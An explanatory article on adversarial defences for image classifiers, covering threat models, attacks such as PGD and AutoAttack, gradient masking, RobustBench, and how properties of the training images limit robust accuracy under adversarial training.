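# How Data and Threat Model Guide the Choice of Adversarial Defence in Image Classification

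## What adversarial defences protect against and where they act

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, even though its true label stays the same. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial defences are methods for making classifiers withstand such images. Some change how the classifier learns, some treat the image or adjust the model at prediction time, and others change the rule that turns an image into a label.

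All of these attacks happen at prediction time, after training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them evasion attacks. Tampering with the training images is a separate problem with different remedies. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) warn in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* that adversarial training, the best-known defence against altered inputs, may do nothing against backdoors that an attacker plants through poisoned data.

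### How small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear score to explain the phenomenon. A toy version of their argument starts with a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The toy classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products and answers "cat" if the total is positive or "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a cat scores +0.60.

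The attacker may move each number by at most 8/255, about 0.031, which is 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. So the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each move takes only about 0.0003 off the score. But there are 3,072 of them, and together they take off 0.96. The score falls to −0.36 and the label flips to "dog". (The sum ignores pixels that are already fully dark or fully bright and cannot move further.)

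In general, changing each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ can shift a linear score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. In the toy case, the typical shift from noise is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. A classifier can therefore handle grainy camera images well and still fail against an attacker.

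Goodfellow and his co-authors also showed the effect on real data by training a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of images altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$. That is a large budget, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered versions easily.

Not everyone accepts linearity as the cause. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that researchers built a linear classifier without the weakness and showed that the weakness need not grow with the number of inputs. Others attribute it to features that predict the label well on ordinary images but stop being useful under small perturbations. The toy case still shows how an imperceptible change can have a large effect, whatever the cause.

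### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and wants, and which changes they may make to the image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of the defence, arguing that without one, no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the target network. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which show how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. An attacker with query access can only submit images and see the network's outputs. A transfer attacker may lack query access too, and builds adversarial examples on a substitute network in the hope that they also fool the target. Researchers mostly test against the white-box attacker because, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More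 Measurable Objectives* (2025), full access permits the strongest attacks and a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is known.

Papers that report white-box robustness can mean different things by "white-box". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a white-box attacker knows the network and the defence, except for the random numbers that the defence will draw at test time. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a white-box attacker knows the target network but is unaware of the defence, and an attacker who is aware of it is called "adaptive". From here on, "white-box" means that the attacker knows both the network and the defence.

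The allowed change is usually a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change to an image under a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm takes the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets the attacker concentrate the whole budget in a few places. A change that fits one budget can exceed the other. Moving all 3,072 numbers of the toy image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that is common for images of that size. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single number by half the brightness range, which the L-infinity budget forbids.

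Some attacks are not limited by either norm. A patch attack replaces one region of the image with arbitrary content. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) list physical versions that use stickers, printed images, projected light and 3D-printed objects. Unbounded attacks have no size limit and require only that a person would still give the image its true label. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) consider small-norm robustness necessary but not sufficient. It dominates the literature partly because it is easy to define.

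Finally, attacks differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose in advance. Defenders normally test against untargeted attacks, since a classifier that resists them also resists targeted ones. Athalye et al. made an exception for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested targeted attacks there because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is hardly a security failure.

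### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Certified accuracy is the share that it provably labels correctly under every perturbation up to a stated size.

Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every allowed perturbation, but computing it exactly is intractable in general. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. An attack can only show that some images break, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack may later lower. A certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly without an attack, the best available attack breaks 30 of those 90, and a certificate covers 45, then robust accuracy is between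 45% and 60%. The remaining 15 images have been neither broken nor certified. Some certificates also carry a small chance of error, such as those in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), which come from random sampling.

### Attacks as measuring instruments

Since most published figures are upper bounds, their worth depends on the attack behind them. The standard building block is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the L-infinity norm as

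$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its true label, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, and the sign function keeps only "up" or "down". The attack moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the operator $\Pi$ then clips the result back into the set of allowed images around the original. The attack typically starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the step tens or hundreds of times. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow et al., which for the toy classifier is exactly the attack described above.

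Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. But PGD can do much worse when used carelessly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function. One network produced such large scores that nearly all its gradients rounded to zero, so PGD made no progress. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

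That network is an example of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail because the gradients are uninformative, so the classifier only looks robust. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Signs of gradient masking include query attacks that outperform white-box attacks, and attacks that still fail when the perturbation budget is unlimited.

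Attackers can get around much of the gradient masking with two techniques. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) deals with defences that use randomness, such as randomly resizing each image. The attacker computes the gradient under many random draws and follows the average, since the gradient from any single draw may point the wrong way. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step when computing the output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a denoiser, whose output resembles its input, the approximation can be a function that returns the image unchanged.

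Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses and reduce their step size when progress stalls, one searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and one uses only the network's outputs. Each attack runs on the images on which the earlier ones failed. AutoAttack cut the reported robust accuracy by more than 10% on 13 of more than 50 published models, but Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimal test.

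In an adaptive attack, the attacker goes further by studying a particular defence and designing the attack around it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, although nearly all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody could automate this work, but AI agents have since automated some of it. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as clean exercises but only 9 of 51 in the original research code. Coding agents have improved a great deal since those results from early 2025.

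### What RobustBench records

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack in the same way to every entry. Its main tables cover ImageNet and two sets of 32 × 32 photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the L2 budget for the CIFAR sets is 0.5. The tables list each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, lowest robust accuracy under any attack so far, architecture and whether training used extra data. One early leader on CIFAR-10, trained with extra data, had 92.23% clean accuracy, 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack. Separate tables cover common corruptions, which degrade image quality without any attacker.

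Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard if they have zero gradients, randomness in their predictions, or an optimisation loop that runs for each image, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably. The leaderboard therefore cannot compare randomised purifiers or smoothed classifiers with adversarially trained networks. It also lacks ordinary, undefended networks for reference, a gap that *VanillaBench* (2026) aims to fill. Practitioners can use RobustBench to find the strongest adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, but it is little help in choosing between families of defence.

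### From training data to label

The families are easiest to tell apart by following one photograph, say of a stop sign, through a system.

Training-time defences act while engineers collect labelled images and fit the network's weights to them. The main one is adversarial training, in which an attack alters images during training and the network learns to minimise its loss on the worst changes the attack can find. Prediction then takes no more computation than usual.

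Test-time defences act when an image arrives for classification, by which point it may already have been altered. Purification passes the image through a denoiser or a generative model (a network that has learned what images of some kind look like) before the classifier receives it. Other methods briefly adapt the classifier to the incoming image. Wang and colleagues consider test-time defences well suited to older models that nobody will retrain and to services run by third parties. These defences require extra computation for every image and usually reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

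Last, the network computes a score for each class, and a rule chooses the label, usually the class with the highest score. Classifier-level defences change this stage. They may take a vote over many noisy copies of the image, compare how well a generative model of each class accounts for the image, mix the outputs of two networks, or abstain when the evidence is weak.

Other authors classify defences differently. Wu and colleagues divide a system's life into five stages and find defences against adversarial examples in three of them, including a separate pre-training stage for robust architectures. Wang and colleagues add "preemptive" defences, which protect an image by altering it before its owner publishes it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues group defences by technique and put detector networks in the same category as changes to training.

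Some methods would straddle the lines under any scheme. Randomised smoothing replaces a base classifier $f$ with

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left(f(x+\delta)=c\right), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Randomized smoothing labels an image with the class that $f$ returns most often when Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ is added to it. This is a new decision rule, but the system has to estimate its output at test time by classifying many noisy copies. Training matters too. In experiments reported in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020), smoothing was ineffective unless the base classifier had been trained on noisy images. Smoothing fits best with the classifier-level defences because the proof of robustness applies to the vote over noisy copies.

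Where a defence acts largely determines what its user must supply. Adversarial training requires control over the training run, purification needs a good model of clean images in the domain, and smoothing needs time for many predictions per image. Which family to try first therefore depends on the available images and the expected attacker. A clinic with a few hundred labelled scans and a classifier bought from a vendor has different options from a company with millions of photographs and its own computing cluster, and the choice for either may change if the attacker can read the weights.

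## How the image data limit what any defence can achieve

The best ordinary networks' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within 3 percentage points of that on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. The gap in robust accuracy after adversarial training is much larger. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) reports robust accuracy of 89.3% on MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a budget almost ten times smaller. The training method is the same, so much of the difference must come from the images.

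*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how a data set's properties affect robustness. These properties include the number of training samples, the distance between classes, the number of pixels, how images spread out within a class and the quality of the labels. Some are easy to measure on one's own images, though others appear mainly in theorems.

### Sample size

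The best-known theoretical result comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The paper models two classes of images, each with $d$ pixel values. An image in the first class is a fixed pattern $\theta^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel, and an image in the second class is $-\theta^*$ plus the same kind of noise. The pattern has Euclidean length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry is about 1 in size, while $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. With noise that large, one pixel is almost useless for identifying the class, but all the pixels together are enough.

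One labelled image is enough to learn an accurate classifier here. The learner multiplies the image by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier, which with high probability misclassifies at most 1% of new images. To get the same error under an L-infinity attack of size $\epsilon$, the number of samples $n$ has to satisfy, up to constants,

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

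Below the left-hand limit no learner succeeds, and at the right-hand limit simple averaging does. (The upper limit holds for budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. For smaller budgets, one sample is still enough.)

An example with $d$ = 10,000, a pattern of +1s and −1s, $\sigma$ = 5 and $\epsilon$ = 0.25 shows why the extra samples are needed. After one labelled image, a new image of the first class scores 10,000 on average, with a random spread of about 2,600, so ordinary mistakes are very rare. But each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise of size 5, so the weights average about 4.1 in magnitude. The attacker can therefore lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 10,200, and just over half of the images change label. Averaging four labelled images halves the noise in the weights. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,400, and fewer than one image in a thousand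 changes label. The noise in the weights mostly cancels on ordinary images but adds up under attack, much as small pixel changes did in the toy cat-and-dog classifier.

In this example, robust accuracy needs only a few samples where clean accuracy needs one, but the gap grows with the square root of the dimension $d$. Going from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 pixels multiplies $d$ by 16 and the number of images needed for robust accuracy by four, while one image is still enough for clean accuracy.

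The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, so a better one doesn't help. In the proof, the attacker estimates each image's class pattern as well as the samples allow, then subtracts that estimate from the image. With few samples, the estimate is small enough to fit the attacker's budget, and subtracting it makes the two classes indistinguishable to anyone who has seen only those samples. Extra images, or a generative model trained on other data, add information beyond the samples covered by the theorem.

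Schmidt and colleagues also study the Bernoulli model, in which every pixel is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$, where $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. One image is again enough for clean accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ images to be robust. But a non-linear classifier can first set each pixel to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 if it is negative, which undoes every perturbation smaller than 1. One image is then also enough for 99% robust accuracy. This step fails on Gaussian data, where many pixel values lie close to zero and a small perturbation can change their sign.

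Real image sets behave much as the two models predict. MNIST pixels are mostly near black or near white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed far fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. Even without adversarial training, the modified network came close to the best published results of the time against a budget of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the thresholding layer made no significant difference. A histogram of pixel values is therefore worth checking before collecting more data, since thresholding may be enough for scanned text or line drawings but won't be enough for photographs.

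The same team trained networks on random subsets of each dataset. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images of house-number digits, accuracy on clean images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy on attacked images did. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy under attack was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on training images.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a much harsher case. Each image has one faint pixel whose sign always matches the label. The remaining pixels are strong, each +1 or −1, and they also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule. An ordinary classifier uses the faint pixel and is always right. An attacker can erase that pixel, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, in effect by memorising the label of every combination of strong pixels. With a million training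 images, 27 pixels are enough to keep any learning algorithm's average robust accuracy below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

This is a worst case, because natural images don't get their labels from an arbitrary rule. Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks built so that their output can never change by more than their input does. Larger training sets reliably improved the networks' robustness. The networks could also fit the training images robustly, which suggests that their design was not the limiting factor. Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance.

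The benefit of more training data may depend on the dataset. When Ding and colleagues varied the training set from 1,000 images upwards, robust accuracy on variants of MNIST stopped improving at about 27,000 images, while on CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full set. A practitioner can run the same test by training on a quarter, a half and all of the available images. If robust accuracy is still rising with the full set, more data will probably help.

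### Class separation

The need for extra samples also depends on how far apart the classes are. Bhattacharjee and co-authors, whose work Xiong and colleagues summarise, found that for linear classifiers, the gap between the number of samples needed for robust and for ordinary learning grows with dimension when the budget is close to the distance between classes, but disappears when the budget is much smaller.

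If a cat image and a dog image differ by at most 0.05 in any pixel, the image halfway between them differs from each by at most 0.025, which is within a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031). Any label a classifier gives the halfway image is wrong for at least one of the two originals. A fully robust classifier can therefore exist only if images of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart.

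Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Restricted ImageNet, in the last row below, contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes. Distances are in the L-infinity norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Image set | Usual budget $\epsilon$ | Smallest distance between classes, within training set | Smallest distance from a test image to another class | Training-set distance divided by $\epsilon$ |
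|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

All four ratios are above 2. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is unusually small, but at the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, the ratio would still be about 11. At a budget of 0.3, the ratio for MNIST would be 2.5, narrowly above 2. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training examples, which are two copies of one image with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a similar handful of such examples.

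Yang and colleagues also proved that enough separation guarantees a robust and accurate rule. The rule measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. If an attacker moves it by $r$, it is at most $r$ from its own class and still at least $r$ from the rest. (The rule relies on knowing every possible image of each class, so nobody can actually build it. A nearest-neighbour classifier on a finite training set is only an approximation.)

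To measure separation on one's own data, compute for each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$

$$s(x_i) = \min_{j:\,y_j \neq y_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

in the norm of the threat model. In practice:

1. Put the images in the form in which the attacker will alter them, with the same resolution and pixel range.
2. For every training image, find the nearest training image with a different label. Then find the nearest differently labelled training image for every test image. Use exact search, since an approximate index can miss the closest pair and make the classes look further apart than they are.
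3. Look at the closest pairs by eye, correct wrong labels and remove duplicates and unreadable images.
4. Compare the smallest remaining distance with $2\epsilon$, and note what share of images falls below it.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 this means about 1.1 billion pairs, a routine job for one graphics card.

A failed check is strong evidence, but a pass is much weaker. If genuine pairs lie closer than $2\epsilon$, no defence can protect both images at that budget, and the options are to accept a smaller budget, merge the two classes or let the classifier abstain on such images. Most sets of photographs will pass easily, because two photographs count as 0.2 apart in the L-infinity norm if just one of their 3,072 numbers differs by 0.2. Small data sets also look better separated than they are, because adding images can only lower the minimum distance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge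 that their measurements cover the images in hand rather than the full distribution behind them.

A pass also doesn't mean that training will find the robust rule. When Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy reached about 93% on attacked training images but only 43.5% on attacked test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. With the best of their robust training methods, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and cut the gap between training and test images from 43 to 26 points. With plain adversarial training, it slightly lowered robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to weak training methods rather than a limit in the data, while Prach and Lampert blame a shortage of images. Both could be right, since a better method would need fewer images.

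The average distance between classes doesn't predict robustness on its own. Ding and colleagues made three versions of MNIST and matched this distance across them. They blurred the digits in the first, shrank the pixel range of the originals in the second, and shrank the pixel range of pure black-and-white copies in the third. At one matched distance, robustness was 91.3% for the blurred digits, 94.6% for the rescaled originals and 98.6% for the rescaled black-and-white copies.

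### Dimension, resolution and concentration

It is tempting to blame the number of pixels, since an attacker who can move more of them has more to work with. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, examined that idea. Images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 fill a cube with one dimension per value. In a high-dimensional cube, any region that takes up half the volume has almost everything else within a short distance of it. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. For a random image of that class, the chance that the classifier is wrong or that an adversarial example lies within L2 distance $\epsilon$ is at least

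$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where $U$ is the peak density of the class compared with images spread evenly over the cube. For evenly spread images $U$ is 1, and at $\epsilon = 1$ the formula gives 99.97%. That is a tiny perturbation, as the diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-sized images is about 55. But real images are far from evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, the images of a class crowd into a small part of the cube, and $U$ can be so large that the formula guarantees nothing.

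Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels, to separate the effect of dimension from that of the distribution. They proved that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at L2 distance $\epsilon$ if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable at $b\epsilon$. The L2 length of the image also grows by a factor of $b$, so the relative size of the perturbation is unchanged. Undefended networks became easier to fool as the digits grew, which the team attributes to weak training. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, tolerating about twice the perturbation when the width doubled.

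They then compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values). Both sets have ten classes, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They therefore attribute susceptibility mainly to the data distribution rather than to dimension itself. However, enlarging a digit adds no new detail, so the theorem doesn't cover images from a better camera, which would add texture as well as pixels.

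Experiments with resized images give less consistent results. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained networks at three input sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing in the same format as MNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They attacked the networks with four gradient-based methods at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. On the two MNIST-style sets, undefended networks were nearly always more robust with smaller images. On CIFAR-100 the original size of 32 × 32 did best, probably because halving it removed detail that the network needed to distinguish a hundred similar classes. The undefended ImageNet networks fell to between 0 and 3.1% accuracy at every size, too low to show a trend. The CIFAR-10 comparison is also weak, because Pan and Zufelt could not train the resized networks beyond 65% accuracy from scratch and had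 to start from weights learned at the original size.

When Pan and Zufelt compressed or smoothed each image before classification, larger images were usually classified more accurately at small perturbation budgets, but their accuracy also tended to fall faster as the budget grew. With JPEG compression, accuracy on full-size ImageNet images was very low at budgets of 8/255 and above. At best, these results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the compression, since Pan and Zufelt describe no attack adapted to it, and Athalye and colleagues had already broken image transformations of this kind.

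The word "concentration" has two senses in this literature, with opposite implications for robustness. For Shafahi and colleagues, a concentrated class is one whose images lie close together, which makes robustness easier. In the papers that Xiong and colleagues review, high concentration means that the region of misclassified images grows quickly when every image moves a little, which makes robustness impossible. Nobody can calculate either quantity exactly for photographs because nobody knows their true distribution. The limited evidence for standard image sets is reassuring. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that estimated the smallest robust error any classifier could have on these sets, and the estimate was zero at the usual budgets.

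Density, or how close together a class's images are, is easier to estimate. One way is to measure the distance between each image and its nearest neighbours with the same label. According to the survey, denser classes tend to have higher robust accuracy, and adversarial examples often turn up in sparse regions. These are correlations, but they can help in choosing where to collect more images if the budget allows only a few.

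### Label noise and the choice of classes

The survey reports that mislabelled training images also affect robust accuracy. One likely reason is that a robust classifier has to give the same label to every image within the budget around a training image. If a cat photograph is labelled "dog", the classifier is therefore trained to label all the cat images around it "dog" as well. A second person can relabel a random sample to estimate how many labels are wrong. The closest pairs from the separation check are also worth inspecting for errors.

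Noise also plays a part in a well-known argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Tsipras and co-authors described a distribution with one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that help with the exceptions. A classifier needs the weak features for high accuracy, but an attacker can reverse them. Yang and colleagues object that the classes in this example overlap, unlike those in the image sets they measured, and that the result requires an attack budget at least as large as the distance between the class averages. The objection is convincing for curated sets such as CIFAR-10, but less so where experts disagree about the labels, because some of those images may have no single right answer.

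Using more classes can help or hurt robustness. According to Xiong and colleagues, splitting a broad class such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog" may improve robustness, since images that share a label then have more in common and the network can represent them more compactly. But each split also creates new pairs of similar images with different labels, so the smallest distance between classes cannot increase and may fall. Splitting also leaves fewer images per class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and some of its classes, such as beavers and otters, look alike. A reasonable compromise is to train on the fine labels and merge them when counting errors, so that an attack that changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog" doesn't count if the application only needs "animal". It is easy to test whether this helps on a given data set.

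### Contrast, brightness and image frequency

Image contrast can affect robustness more than it affects clean accuracy. Pan and Zufelt trained networks on MNIST at half, normal and double contrast, and clean accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.4%. Under attack at 2/255, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others, and under a single-step attack at 16/255 the gap widened to 33 points. This may be partly because halving the contrast halves the pixel differences between a 3 and an 8, while the attacker's budget stays the same. Too much contrast can also reduce robustness. In several CIFAR tests at 16/255, accuracy was lower with double-contrast images than with the originals.

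Ding and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that pixel values matter, because they changed the images but not the task, then trained and tested networks on the changed images. They gradually pushed the pixels of CIFAR-10 towards black or white. Ordinary networks kept nearly their full clean accuracy up to a fairly strong setting. Over the same range, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Pulling the pixels towards middle grey lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. Ding and colleagues also brightened and darkened the images, as different exposure settings would, and robust accuracy again varied widely while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks barely changed. Robust accuracy measured on images from one camera may therefore not hold for images from another.

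Ding and colleagues found no noticeable difference when they let attacks leave the normal brightness range. The robustness gain from saturation therefore doesn't seem to arise because attackers have less room to change saturated pixels, such as a black pixel that cannot get darker. Larger distances between classes explain part of the gain, but not all of it, as the three versions of MNIST with equal distances show.

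These results do not make saturation a defence. In the experiments, the attacker alters the image after saturation, but in a deployed system the attacker normally alters the photograph before any processing, so saturation magnifies the perturbation. At the setting that gave 79.7%, if the attacker raises a middle-grey pixel by 8/255, from 0.50 to about 0.53, saturation raises it further to about 0.85.

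Edges and textures also affect robustness, and a dataset that lowers clean accuracy can make robust accuracy much higher. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST with a version that keeps only the outlines of the clothes. An ordinary network was less accurate on the outlines than on the full images (88.3% against 92.7%), but after adversarial training, robust accuracy was 86.6% on the outlines and 65.3% on the full images.

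Researchers use a Fourier transform to measure fine detail by its frequency, the rate at which pixel values change across the image. The survey recommends training on images with a wide range of frequencies so that the network does not rely on a narrow band that an attacker can exploit. Prach and Lampert kept only the directions in CIFAR-10 images that account for a tiny share of the variation between images, and a network could still classify the result with high accuracy. A robust classifier cannot use these directions, because a small perturbation overwhelms them. In photographs they consist largely of fine detail, so part of a network's high accuracy on clean images may come from signals that any attacker can erase.

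### Properties that change together

The theory behind many of these findings assumes very simple data distributions. Xiong and colleagues note that most of the results they reviewed were derived for uniformly distributed data or for mixtures of Gaussian or Bernoulli distributions, whose assumptions real image sets do not meet. In later work, *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) analysed linear classifiers on Gaussian data whose features differ in how useful they are and how easily an attacker can change them. They found that protecting some directions in the data lowers accuracy, while others can be protected without any loss. This usefully refines the idea that robustness always reduces accuracy, but it gives no way to tell how many directions in a set of photographs can be protected without that loss.

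The survey also warns that most papers study one property at a time, although the properties are hard to change separately. For instance, reducing the dimension of the images tends to reduce the separation between classes, because fewer features remain to tell them apart. The survey adds that there is no standard way to measure separation on a real data set, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

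Shrinking a photograph should help the defender by reducing the number of pixels an attacker can change. It also averages away fine detail, some of which an attacker could have exploited and some of which the classifier needs, and it changes the distance between classes. This may be why Pan and Zufelt found that smaller images helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100. Anyone who changes the resolution, contrast or class list should therefore retrain the network, repeat the separation check and measure robust accuracy again, using a budget that corresponds to the same change in the original photograph. An L2 budget of 0.5 at 32 × 32 pixels corresponds to 1.0 at 64 × 64 if every pixel becomes a block of four, and leaving it at 0.5 would make the larger images look more robust than they are.

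## Adversarial training and its need for data

Adversarial training depends on the image data more directly than any other defence, because it fits the network's weights $\theta$ to attacked versions of the training images. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

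The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on image $x$. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimise the average loss after such attacks. Computing the exact inner maximum is infeasible, so training uses the most harmful change that an attack such as PGD can find. If that attack is weak, the trained network may resist it but still fail against a stronger one.

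### One training step

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained the network that now leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10. With their settings and the plain objective above, one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 1,024 labelled images (2,048 for the largest training sets).
2. Attack every image in the batch while holding the weights fixed. Start from a random change within 8/255, then take ten PGD steps of 2/255, clipping the result to the budget after each one. Ten such steps add up to 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255.
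3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then discard the attacked images.

The next batch needs fresh attacks because the weights have changed. Each attack step takes one forward pass (from image to scores) and one backward pass (from loss to gradient), the same as an ordinary training step. With $k$ attack steps, a training step therefore takes up to $k+1$ times as much compute as usual, or 11 times for $k = 10$. Bartoldson and colleagues put the figure at 9, probably because the attack needs gradients only for the pixels and can skip those for the weights. At that rate, a run that would have taken a week takes about two months. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, says these repeated attacks make the method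 difficult to scale up.

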